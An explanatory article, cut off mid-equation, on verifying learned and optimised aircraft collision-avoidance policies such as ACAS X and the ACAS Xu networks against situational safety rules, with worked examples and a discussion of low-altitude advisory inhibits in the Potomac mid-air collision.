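# Checking learned collision-avoidance policies against context-dependent safety rules

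## What is a learned collision-avoidance policy, and what is a situational rule?

An airborne collision-avoidance system monitors the traffic around an aircraft and tells the pilot what to do when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, the other aircraft is the intruder, and the instruction, such as "climb" or "do not descend", is an advisory. Real collisions are too rare to be useful for measuring safety, so the usual measure is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

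Large airliners have long carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose logic engineers wrote by hand over several decades. Its successor, the ACAS X family, has versions for airliners (Xa), uncrewed aircraft (Xu) and helicopters (Xr). Its designers specify a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a penalty for each bad outcome, and a computer then calculates the best advisory for every situation in the model. The result is a policy, a function from the observed state to an action. Researchers have produced similar policies for ships and driverless cars, often by training a neural network. Nobody wrote these policies line by line, so people can't tell what one does in a given case by reading it.

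### Hand-written logic and optimised tables

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the core steps of TCAS. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it alerts. It then models a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second pilot delay and an acceleration of a quarter g, and chooses the direction that gives more separation. Finally, it advises the gentlest vertical rate that still provides the required separation. According to slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an encounter must meet both a horizontal and a vertical test before TCAS issues such an advisory, and the thresholds grow with altitude.

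Many other rules supplement this core, covering sensor noise, slow pilots, several intruders at once, and when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. Engineers revise them when they find a gap. For example, an FAA booklet on TCAS II describes how version 7.1 changed the reversal logic for "vertical chase" situations. A specialist can trace an advisory back to the rule that produced it, but every revision is laborious because the rules interact.

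At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped to design TCAS, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, treated the problem instead as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of decisions over time. An MDP has four ingredients:

- A **state** *s* holds everything that matters for predicting what comes next. Their simplest model has five variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time to closest approach, and the current advisory with the seconds left until the pilot responds.
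- An **action** *a* is an advisory, or silence.
- The **transition probability** *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ one second later.
- The **cost** *C*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate price of taking action *a* in state *s*.

The aim is to make the expected sum of costs as small as possible. Let *J*ₖ(*s*, *a*) be the expected cost over *k* steps of taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards, with *J*₀ equal to zero everywhere. Then the Bellman equation links each step to the one after it:

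$$J_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'} J_{k-1}(s',a')$$

The policy takes the lowest-cost action in each state, π(*s*) = arg minₐ *J*(*s*, *a*). Much of the later literature defines the same policy with rewards instead of costs, so the best action has the highest value.

Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards from the moment of closest approach, when the collision cost depends on whether the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically. One second earlier, the cost of each action is its immediate cost plus the average of the costs that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. The same calculation is repeated for each earlier second of the encounter. Because altitude and speed vary continuously, the designers approximate them with a grid of points. The grid for the five-variable model has 8.7 million points, and one processor core can fill in the table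 of costs in under a minute. In flight, the computer only has to estimate the state and look up the answer in the table.

Designers express their priorities through the costs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos set the cost of an NMAC at 1, an alert at 0.01, a reversal at 0.01 and a strengthened advisory at 0.009, with a reward of 0.0001 for each second without an alert. One NMAC therefore costs as much as 100 alerts, so an alert is worth issuing, roughly, only if it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. Alerts need some cost because pilots learn to ignore a system that alerts too often, and such a system can push an aircraft towards a third one. However, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos call their choice of exact numbers somewhat arbitrary.

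The expected costs of different advisories can be close. In one simulated head-on encounter with a climbing intruder, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descend advisory, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb advisory. The optimised logic issued the descend advisory, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart. In the same encounter, TCAS first issued a climb advisory and reversed it ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart.

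Across a million simulated head-on encounters, the optimised logic had 3 near mid-air collisions and TCAS had 169. The optimised logic also issued about 30% fewer alerts. The comparison was biased in its favour because the simulator moved the aircraft according to the same model for which the table was optimal. Later tests on recorded radar data and more realistic encounter models still found a safety advantage over TCAS, but a smaller one. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that ACAS X had 47% less collision risk and 40% fewer alerts than TCAS.

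Some of the behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the intruder is at nearly the same altitude, the optimised logic waits until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, although no one had written a rule telling it to. A less welcome surprise was that ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because the designers had not included such approaches in the model. A policy can therefore improve the overall figures while getting worse in one recognisable kind of situation.

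### What "learned" can mean

The ACAS X table is calculated by solving the Bellman equation for given transition probabilities and costs, with no training. If the table gives bad advice, the fault lies in the model, the costs, the grid or the state estimate. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, describes the ACAS X family as using machine learning, which is a loose use of the term.

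A neural network trained to imitate such a table is learned in the ordinary sense, because training adjusts its weights until its outputs come close to the table's entries. The network inherits the table's faults and adds errors of its own, both at the grid points, where its outputs may not match the entries, and between them, where the table has no entries.

In reinforcement learning, the designers still choose the costs or rewards, but the algorithm improves the policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, without going through every state. This suits problems such as driving, which often have too many variables for a grid. However, it produces no reference table to compare the policy with, and the policy is based on little experience in situations that were rare during training.

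### The ACAS Xu prototype

Most of the research on checking such policies uses one set of neural networks, made for an early version of ACAS Xu. That version gives advice on turning only. Its input has seven parts:

| Input | Symbol | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | ρ | feet |
| Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | θ | radians |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | ψ | radians |
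| Ownship speed | v_own | feet per second |
| Intruder speed | v_int | feet per second |
| Time until vertical separation is lost | τ | seconds |
| Previous advisory | a_prev | one of five |

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no action needed), weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second).

The networks were developed to solve a storage problem. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table that originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the values changed smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but the remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still took up more than 2 GB. Because certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive, the goal was a version under 120 MB that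 could run on older hardware.

Julian and colleagues first trained a network to minimize mean squared error, the usual training target, which makes the network's scores close to the table's on average. In many states, though, the best and second-best advisories have almost the same score, so a tiny error can swap them and make the aircraft turn the other way or not at all. Where the table advised a turn, a network trained this way gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. They then increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high, and agreement on turns rose to 90–94%.

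One large network took fifty times as long as the table to produce an answer, too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders every second. The developers therefore split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, which leaves each network with five inputs. After some repairs to the training data, the 45 networks had a slightly lower NMAC probability than the table over ten million simulated encounters (1.451 against 1.472 in ten thousand), but they reversed their advisories slightly more often (3.1% against 2.7%).

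The networks that other researchers use are closely related to these. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers, that together take up less than 3 MB. The lowest score marks the best advisory in the *Reluplex* networks, but the highest does in Julian and colleagues' account, so a rule about scores has to be written for the convention in use. These 45 networks became a standard benchmark, and *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on re-checking networks after compression, still uses them.

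Katz and colleagues call these networks an early prototype, as does the title of Bak and Tran (2022), *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They are not the system used in flight. *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) notes that the ACAS Xu published by standards bodies in the US and Europe uses lookup tables totalling 5 GB. A fault in the public networks is therefore no evidence of the same fault in the standard system, nor is a proof about them evidence that the standard system is safe. The networks are useful as a realistic test case that anyone can download.

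### Rules for particular situations

The costs in an MDP say how bad things are in general. Pilots, regulators and engineers also hold more specific expectations, of the form "in this situation, do this" or "in this situation, never do that". Such a situational rule joins a condition on the situation to a constraint on the action. In symbols, if φ is the condition and *B* the set of permitted actions, a policy π obeys the rule when

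$$\text{for every state } s:\quad \varphi(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s) \in B$$

One of the rules that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks requires "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left, so *B* contains only that advisory. Another forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing, so *B* contains the four turns. Writing a rule includes choosing numbers for words like "near", because a computer can't check the rule without them. A single state that meets the condition and gets a forbidden action is a counterexample, which is enough to show that the policy breaks the rule.

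A rule such as "never advise a descent below this height" is stricter than a penalty because it allows no exceptions. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggested that designers could add height above the ground to the state and attach a large penalty to descend advisories at low altitude, but a high enough risk of collision could still outweigh that penalty. A policy that doesn't take height as an input, such as one based on the five-variable model, can follow the rule only by never advising a descent. Designers can still enforce the rule outside the policy, with an inhibit that suppresses descend advisories near the ground.

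### Testing, falsification and proof

Testing a policy means running it on a sample of situations and counting what happens. This gives estimates of how often things go wrong, such as the NMAC probabilities above, and works for any policy that a simulator can run. Testing cannot establish that a rule holds everywhere, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously and, as Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, simulations cover only a finite number of encounters.

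Falsification uses the same simulators to search for a counterexample, a situation in which the policy fails. The algorithm steers each new trial towards situations where earlier trials came close to failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) survey such methods for aircraft and driverless cars. A counterexample proves that the policy can fail. If a long search by a good algorithm finds none, that is some reason for confidence in the policy, but it doesn't prove the policy safe.

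A proof covers every state that meets the rule's condition, including states nobody thought to test. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, treats the network's arithmetic as a set of constraints, adds the rule's condition and the opposite of its required action, and looks for an input that satisfies them all. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several rules about the ACAS Xu networks.

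Any of these methods can examine either a single decision or a whole encounter. An open-loop check compares the policy's advisory in one state with the rule. A closed-loop check tracks the motion of both aircraft and the successive advisories, second by second, to determine whether an NMAC can result. A policy can pass the open-loop check at every step and still fail the closed-loop check. For example, a policy might respond to an oncoming intruder by alternating between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. It obeys the rule for intruders ahead because it never issues "clear of conflict", yet it flies almost straight into the other aircraft. Conversely, a policy may fail an open-loop check in a state that no real encounter would produce.

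For this reason, Julian and Kochenderfer regard open-loop rules about the networks as sanity checks, and say that a safety guarantee must account for the aircraft's motion. The usual tool is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach and then checks whether any of them is an NMAC. The result depends on the assumptions about motion. Bak and Tran assume an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, perfect sensors, and an ownship that carries out each advisory exactly and immediately. Real encounters are harder, so a proof of safety under these assumptions would not guarantee safety in practice, but a collision would show that the system can fail even in easier conditions.

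## How can an optimal policy be unsafe in a particular situation?

An optimal policy minimizes expected cost, which is an average calculated from the designers' model. Its advice can therefore be dangerous in a situation that the model leaves out or whose probability the model underestimates.

The simplest policy that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed issues no advisory when an intruder is on a collision course and five seconds or less away. In their model, pilots take exactly five seconds to respond to a first advisory, so one issued this late changes nothing and only adds the penalty for alerting. A real pilot might respond in two seconds, and most people writing a situational rule would require an alert here. If the model includes some probability of a faster response, the policy alerts closer to the collision. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the model behind ACAS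 X covers a wide range of response delays.

That failure came from an assumption about pilots. Others come from the cost function, facts missing from the state, the grid used to discretize the state space, and the neural network that replaces the table.

### The price of an alert

If alerts carry a penalty, the optimal policy allows some risk of collision to reduce the number of alerts. When Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos set the penalty close to zero, their logic alerted in every simulated encounter and prevented every near mid-air collision. Pilots would soon ignore such a system. Even TCAS, which alerts less often, gives many unnecessary advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that 51% of those recorded in the US over about four years came from aircraft flying safely by sight with 500 feet of vertical separation.

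Reducing alerts can substantially increase near mid-air collisions (NMACs). In one set of simulations, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos raised the penalty for an alert from 0.01 to 0.1. Alerts fell from 963 to 831 per thousand encounters, while NMACs rose from about 0.3 to 2.9 per thousand, or roughly one more NMAC for every 50 alerts avoided. The extra NMACs tend to occur in encounters where an early alert would usually have been unnecessary and the danger becomes clear only late.

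Designers can look for these weak spots by computing the probability of an NMAC from each of the 8.7 million grid states, using the same method that computes expected costs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos did this in less than a minute. Simulating every state separately would take 100 days, even at one second per state. However, the computed probabilities distinguish situations only by the state variables, so they can't reveal a danger that depends on anything else.

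### Advice that suits the typical encounter

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the ACAS X model treats an intruder's future accelerations as random, with an average of zero. But real pilots have plans, and a descending aircraft is often about to level off at an altitude that a controller has assigned.

The ACAS X team took such habits into account when it tuned the logic against recorded traffic. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe encounters in which one aircraft is level and another is levelling off 1,000 feet above or below it. If an alert was necessary, the team preferred a mild one such as "level off", because the pilot probably meant to do that anyway. A mild alert suits most of these encounters but can be harmful if the other aircraft doesn't level off.

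In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) found a real case in run 13, a development version of the ACAS X tables, by comparing the tables' advice with advice they could prove safe. Two aircraft are flying head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet above the ownship and descending at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute (33 feet per second).

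If both continue, they pass through the same altitude after about 10 seconds, while they are still more than 1,900 feet apart horizontally. When they meet, the ownship is safely above the intruder:

$$(33 + 25)\times 20 - 600 = 560\ \text{ft}$$

The run 13 table advises "do not climb". Suppose the pilot obeys at once and slows the climb at a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second squared. The ownship rises another 68 feet before it is level. Meanwhile the intruder descends 500 feet, so the gap when they meet is

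$$600 - 500 - 68 = 32\ \text{ft}$$

The advisory has turned a safe pass into an NMAC. Even if the pilot took five seconds to respond, the aircraft would still be only about 70 feet apart vertically when they came within 500 feet horizontally.

The advice makes more sense if the intruder is about to level off. This table extends the same arithmetic to that possibility, assuming that any levelling off starts at once and at a quarter of g. It gives the vertical gap when the aircraft meet:

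| | Intruder keeps descending | Intruder levels off |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownship keeps climbing** | 560 ft | 99 ft |
| **Ownship levels off** | 32 ft | 494 ft |

Let *p* be the probability that the intruder levels off, in which case continuing to climb causes an NMAC and "do not climb" prevents it. If we ignore later advisories, issuing no alert leads to an NMAC with probability *p*, and issuing "do not climb" leads to one with probability 1 − *p*. With a penalty of 1 for an NMAC and 0.01 for an alert, "do not climb" has the lower expected penalty whenever *p* is above 0.505. It is then the optimal choice of the two, even though it causes an NMAC every time the intruder keeps descending.

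This is a simplified account of how such advice could arise. Jeannin and colleagues' comparison covers what the table advises but doesn't establish why the optimisation produced that entry. They point out that aircraft with high vertical rates may, in some cases, be more likely to level off than to continue.

A first advisory can be reasonable even if following it for the whole encounter would be dangerous, because ACAS X makes a new decision every second and the Bellman equation scores each advisory on the assumption that the best available ones will follow it. In this encounter there is time for a correction. If the system advised a descent at 1,500 feet per minute 13 seconds after "do not climb", and the pilot began accelerating downward at a third of g three seconds later, the aircraft would still pass just over 100 feet apart. When Jeannin and colleagues used states like this one to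 build test encounters for the full system, later advisories resolved many of them. The ACAS X team had also independently found this particular behaviour in simulation and was revising it.

The example is therefore poor evidence about the system aircraft carry now, but better evidence of what an optimised table can contain. The reply also depends on a second advisory arriving in time and the pilot following it. With no advisory at all, the encounter would have been safe if both aircraft had continued as they were.

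The designers were aware of the general risk. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010), a Lincoln Laboratory conference paper, warns that an inaccurate model could leave vulnerabilities in the deployed system. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos later tested this by optimising a policy for one level of random acceleration and simulating it at others. The policy performed worse when the simulated level was higher than the modelled one, but it still outperformed TCAS at every level tested. They also optimised a policy against the worst of three models at each step. On encounters based on radar data, this reduced NMACs from about 0.9 to 0.3 per thousand encounters and increased alerts from 932 to 963 per thousand. These results are reassuring about average performance, but they are less informative about a specific intention, such as levelling off at an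 assigned altitude, which random accelerations represent badly.

### A fact missing from the state

The state may leave out relevant facts, such as an intruder's intention or the terrain. None of the five state variables in the vertical version of ACAS X gives the height of the ground below.

Let *z* stand for a missing fact. The table has only one cost for each action in state *s*, so that cost has to be an average over the possible values of *z*:

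$$J(s,a)=\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,J(s,z,a)$$

The policy takes the action that is best on average. If a rule requires one action for one value of *z* and a different action for another, the policy can't satisfy it, because the table doesn't distinguish the two situations.

A constructed example shows how bad this can be. The numbers are invented. In ordinary encounters, descending fails 0.1% of the time and climbing fails 0.2% of the time. In one encounter in 1,000, however, there is high ground below that isn't in the state, and descending there fails 90% of the time. Climbing still fails 0.2% of the time. The average failure rate for descending is

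$$0.999 \times 0.1\% + 0.001 \times 90\% \approx 0.19\%$$

This is below the 0.2% for climbing, so descending is optimal. Over a million encounters, the expected numbers of failures are:

| Policy | Ordinary encounters (999,000) | High ground (1,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always descend | 999 | 900 | 1,899 |
| Always climb | 1,998 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Climb only over high ground | 999 | 2 | 1,001 |

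A large enough simulation would correctly show that always descending is safer overall than always climbing. Yet descending over high ground would nearly always be fatal. The third policy is far better than either, but it requires information about where the high ground is.

Designers can't add every relevant fact to the state, because each new variable multiplies the size of the table. Adding 20 possible heights above the ground would turn 8.7 million grid points into 174 million. Katz and colleagues explain in their 2025 review that ACAS X instead adds costs when it looks up the table, including some that inhibit descend advisories near the ground.

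The excess alerts on parallel runway approaches have a similar cause. Two aircraft on normal parallel approaches can look much like two aircraft on a collision course. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest that adapting ACAS X to these approaches may require more information from the neighbouring aircraft.

### Between the grid points

Even when the costs are good and the state is complete, the designers calculate the table only at grid points. For a state in between, ACAS X uses multilinear interpolation, which averages the costs at the surrounding points and gives more weight to the nearer ones. It then issues the advisory with the lowest interpolated cost.

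Interpolation works badly where the true cost changes suddenly. In the five-variable model, the collision cost is 1 if the aircraft meet less than 100 feet apart vertically, which counts as an NMAC. The grid altitudes are also 100 feet apart, so only the grid point at zero lies inside the collision zone. If the aircraft meet 50 feet apart, interpolation gives a cost of 0.5 instead of 1, and at 90 feet it gives 0.1. Run 13 has 50-foot steps near zero, which would confine this error to vertical separations between 50 and 100 feet. Earlier in the encounter, uncertainty about the aircraft's motion makes the costs change more gradually, so interpolation fits them better.

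Interpolation can also produce an action that is best at none of the surrounding points. In another constructed example, climbing costs 0.01 and descending costs 0.10 at one grid point, while at the next point climbing costs 0.10 and descending costs 0.01. Issuing no advisory costs 0.04 at both. Halfway between them, climbing and descending each have an interpolated cost of 0.055, so the system issues no advisory. This may be sensible if waiting would make the right direction clearer, or it may be an error. Checking only the grid points would miss this case, so Jeannin and colleagues give no guarantee for states between the points they checked.

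Some systems use the nearest grid point instead. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the ACAS Xu lookup this way. The advisory then always matches a table entry, but that entry is for a slightly different encounter.

### When a network replaces the table

A network adds its own errors, and they are most common where the policy has to act. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 public ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables at 92–99% of points where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but at only 57–70% of points where it was a turn.

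Julian and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their networks kept the table's best advisories and performed as well as the table in simulation. The two results may not be directly comparable, since Boniol and colleagues tested only the first network for each previous advisory, and their tables may differ from the ones used to train the networks. The gap between "clear of conflict" and the turns is easier to explain, because "clear of conflict" covers large, uniform regions that a network can learn easily, while the regions for different turns are narrow and have complicated boundaries.

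A single accuracy figure can hide frequent errors in the states that need action. If 95% of states needed no action, a network that was right in 98% of those and 60% of the others would have an overall accuracy of 96%. The figure also gives every state equal weight, although some are much more common or dangerous than others.

Splitting a policy among several networks can introduce another error, even if each network is trained accurately. Julian and Kochenderfer built HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu, with separate networks for eight values of the time until vertical separation is lost. The system rounds the time down to the nearest of these values, so with 59 seconds left it uses the network for 40 seconds.

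Many of these mismatches are harmless, because the best two advisories often have similar costs or the next advisory makes up for the error. But some matter, since Bak and Tran found that the early ACAS Xu networks can fail to prevent a collision over a whole encounter.

### More data, a richer state or a new cost?

The right repair depends on the cause:

| Cause | More data | Richer state | New cost |
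|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts cost too much | No | No | Yes, with more alerts |
| The model relies on typical behaviour | Partly, by correcting the probabilities | Yes, if the intruder's intention is available | Usually not |
| A relevant fact is missing | No | Yes | Only by changing the advice everywhere |
| Interpolation between grid points | No | No; a finer grid helps | No |
| The network copies the table badly | Yes, up to the quality of the table | No | No; a different training penalty can help |

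The high-ground example shows why more data may not help. More data would give a more accurate estimate of how often high ground occurs. If the true frequency were above about one encounter in 900, climbing would become optimal, and the policy would climb everywhere. Doubling the penalty for hitting the ground would also make the policy climb everywhere. Failures over high ground would then fall from 900 to 2 per million encounters, but total failures would rise from 1,899 to 2,000. Only a policy that takes the ground into account can reduce the total to 1,001.

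In the "do not climb" case, a higher penalty for NMACs would hardly change the simplified calculation, because both choices risk an NMAC. Better data on how often aircraft level off would improve the estimate of *p*, but the policy would still have to give the same advice whether or not the intruder was going to level off. The policy could distinguish the two cases if the intruder transmitted the altitude at which it was due to level off.

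More experience can help a policy that learns by trial and error if its inputs distinguish the rare situation from the common ones and designers include enough examples of the rare situation in training. Katz and colleagues warn in their 2025 review that deep reinforcement learning for collision avoidance is often brittle and needs careful tuning.

Errors in copying the table are the easiest to remove. Julian and colleagues looked for regions where their networks fitted the table poorly and changed the training to improve the fit there. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied two simplified systems. Their networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and a small lookup table supplied the original advice at the remaining grid points, so the combination matches the original at every grid point, though not necessarily between them. It also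 reproduces any bad advice in the original, so an exact copy of run 13 would still advise "do not climb".

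## What has happened in service when the usual behaviour did not fit the situation?

Jeannin and colleagues found the bad advice in run 13 by computer, in a development version that no airline used. Two later failures happened in service. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The airliner's avoidance system had detected the helicopter but gave the pilots no instruction, because it suppresses instructions close to the ground. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure, although Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

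### Why the system stops giving instructions near the ground

TCAS and ACAS Xa warn pilots in two stages. The first is a traffic alert (officially a "traffic advisory"), a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, an advisory (officially a "resolution advisory") such as "climb" or "level off" usually follows. Airlines train their pilots to obey an advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them otherwise, and not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone.

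Near the ground, inhibits suppress these warnings one after another. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), a guidance document for airlines, gives the heights, which are the same for TCAS and ACAS Xa:

| Height above ground | What the system suppresses |
|---|---|
| Below 1,450 ft | "Increase descent" |
| Below 1,100 ft | "Descend" |
| Below 1,000 ft | All advisories |
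| Below 500 ft | The spoken part of a traffic alert |

Each threshold has a margin of 100 feet either way, so the inhibit doesn't switch on and off repeatedly when an aircraft flies near the threshold. Advisories stop at about 900 feet on the way down and start at about 1,100 feet on the way up.

According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS II, if a "descend" advisory is already in force when the aircraft descends to 1,100 feet, it changes to "do not climb". At the height below which the system suppresses all advisories, the instruction disappears without the usual "clear of conflict" announcement. The FAA warns that this doesn't mean the aircraft are safely separated.

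The system stops advising descents because the aircraft could hit the ground. It also stops advising climbs, to prevent unnecessary alerts. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US accident investigators' final report, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off used to trigger advisories in aircraft coming in to land.

TCAS had trouble telling parked aircraft from airborne ones because older transponders, the radios that report an aircraft's altitude, don't report whether it is airborne. According to the FAA's booklet, TCAS works around this by estimating the elevation of the ground and treating an aircraft with an older transponder as parked if it is less than 360 feet above that estimate. Newer transponders, called Mode S, do report whether the aircraft is airborne, so TCAS could ignore parked aircraft without ignoring airborne ones. But the NTSB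 found that nobody had adjusted the inhibit heights to make use of this.

An inhibit is a situational rule that overrides the policy, so a better policy makes no difference where the inhibit applies. FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% over TCAS and alerts 65% less often, though Kochenderfer and colleagues reported a different balance between safety and alert rate. Below the inhibit height, however, neither system gives an instruction.

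### The collision over the Potomac

PSA Airlines flight 5342, with 64 people on board, was approaching runway 33 at Reagan National Airport at night. A Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along the river on a published helicopter route. Its pilot was wearing night-vision goggles for an annual evaluation. Under visual separation, the helicopter crew was responsible for seeing the airliner and keeping clear of it.

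The airliner's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. The two aircraft kept converging, but the airliner was too low for TCAS to issue a resolution advisory. The announcement didn't indicate where to look, and the pilots were busy with a demanding approach. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact. Investigators later asked five of the airline's pilots about the heights below which TCAS inhibits advisories, and only one could give the height that applied (NTSB slides, 2026).

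The helicopter had no TCAS. Its pilots had tablets that could show nearby traffic using ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions aircraft broadcast about once a second through a system called ADS-B. A tablet could have produced a warning 48 seconds before the collision, but the crew's helmets couldn't receive its sound, and Army pilots told the NTSB that they didn't watch their tablets when flying low on these routes.

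Investigators also worked out what other equipment would have done. FlightGlobal reports testimony by Neal Suchy, who manages the TCAS programme at the FAA, that a prototype of ACAS Xr on the helicopter would have alerted its crew 73 seconds before the collision. The other times in this table come from the NTSB's report:

| Seconds before the collision | Traffic alert | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
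| 73 | Prototype ACAS Xr, in the helicopter | Simulated |
| 59 and 35 | ADS-B In display, in the airliner | Simulated |
| 48 | Tablet, in the helicopter | Simulated; inaudible to the crew |
| About 27 | ACAS Xa, in the airliner | Simulated |
| 19 | TCAS, in the airliner | Yes |

All of these are traffic alerts, so they would have helped only if the pilots had seen the other aircraft and understood the danger. Earlier alerts would have given them longer to look, and the ADS-B In display would have announced the direction, as in "12 o'clock, low, three miles". Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, told Congress that readily available technologies could have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but both aircraft would have been hard to see against city lights on a dark night. Only an advisory would have told either crew what to do even if they had not seen the other aircraft.

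Suchy testified that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have issued an advisory with the current inhibits. To find out what different settings would have done, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each combination of equipment, varying the errors in the measured positions. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts and followed each first advisory after five seconds. The NTSB reports how much the risk of an NMAC fell compared with the equipment actually on board:

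| Airliner | Helicopter | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, advisories allowed down to 300 ft | No system | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, advisories allowed down to 300 ft | No system | More than 90% |
| TCAS, current inhibits | Prototype ACAS Xr | More than 50% |

Lowering the inhibit altitude would have removed most of the risk, even with the old hand-written logic. ACAS Xa would have reduced the risk further, but only if the inhibit had allowed it to alert the pilots.

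The draft design of ACAS Xr also stops alerting at low height, below 200 feet, which was the maximum height of the helicopter's route. The accident helicopter was above that height. A crew that kept to the maximum would have had little or no help from ACAS Xr, although their aircraft would have been further below the airliner. Lincoln Laboratory told the NTSB that lowering the limit to 100 feet would significantly increase the system's benefit.

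The limits of the alerting systems were only a small part of what went wrong, and the NTSB listed them as a contributing factor. It said the probable cause was mainly procedural: the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and hadn't acted on evidence of the danger, and controllers relied too heavily on visual separation. It also listed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, an overloaded control tower, and altimeter errors that the Army hadn't explained to its pilots.

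A National Academies committee reached a similar view of how the protections work together. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that Wesley Olson of Lincoln Laboratory described three layers: the design of routes and traffic flow, separation by controllers or pilots, and collision avoidance as the last resort. All three had gaps that night. A helicopter at the route's maximum height had at most 75 feet of vertical clearance from an airliner landing on runway 33, so two aircraft could have followed the published procedures exactly and still passed within the 100 feet of vertical separation that defines an NMAC.

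### Should the inhibits be lower?

There are reasons to lower the inhibits besides the simulations. Ground traffic, one of the original reasons for them, is easier to filter out now that transponders report whether an aircraft is airborne. Pilots also respond differently to an advisory, and the NTSB thinks the crew of flight 5342 would probably have followed one because their training required it.

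However, Lincoln Laboratory simulated only one encounter, and it clearly needed an advisory. Lower inhibits could also trigger advisories in encounters that don't need them. Around Reagan National, aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. Many of these encounters wouldn't have met the other conditions for an advisory, but some might have. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wagner (2026) describes the current inhibit heights as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts.

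A nuisance alert is also more disruptive at 400 feet than at 4,000. The system can't safely issue a descend advisory to a landing aircraft, so the useful advisories are to level off or climb, and following either usually means abandoning the landing. That adds work for the crew and puts another aircraft back into busy airspace. Even a climb advisory may be unavailable in some aircraft, because the FAA allows it to be inhibited in certain flap and landing configurations.

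Pilots also may not obey the advisories. According to The Air Current, Suchy testified that more than 90% of pilots follow the most common advisories above 2,000 feet, but that compliance drops significantly at lower altitudes. The simulated pilots always complied. If only half of real pilots did, and an ignored advisory had no effect, a 90% reduction in risk would shrink to 45%.

A late response can be almost as bad as none. Suppose the system issues a climb advisory *T* seconds before the aircraft meet, and the pilot of an aircraft in level flight waits *d* seconds, then accelerates upward at *a* until the climb rate reaches *v*. The height gained is

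$$h = v(T-d)-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

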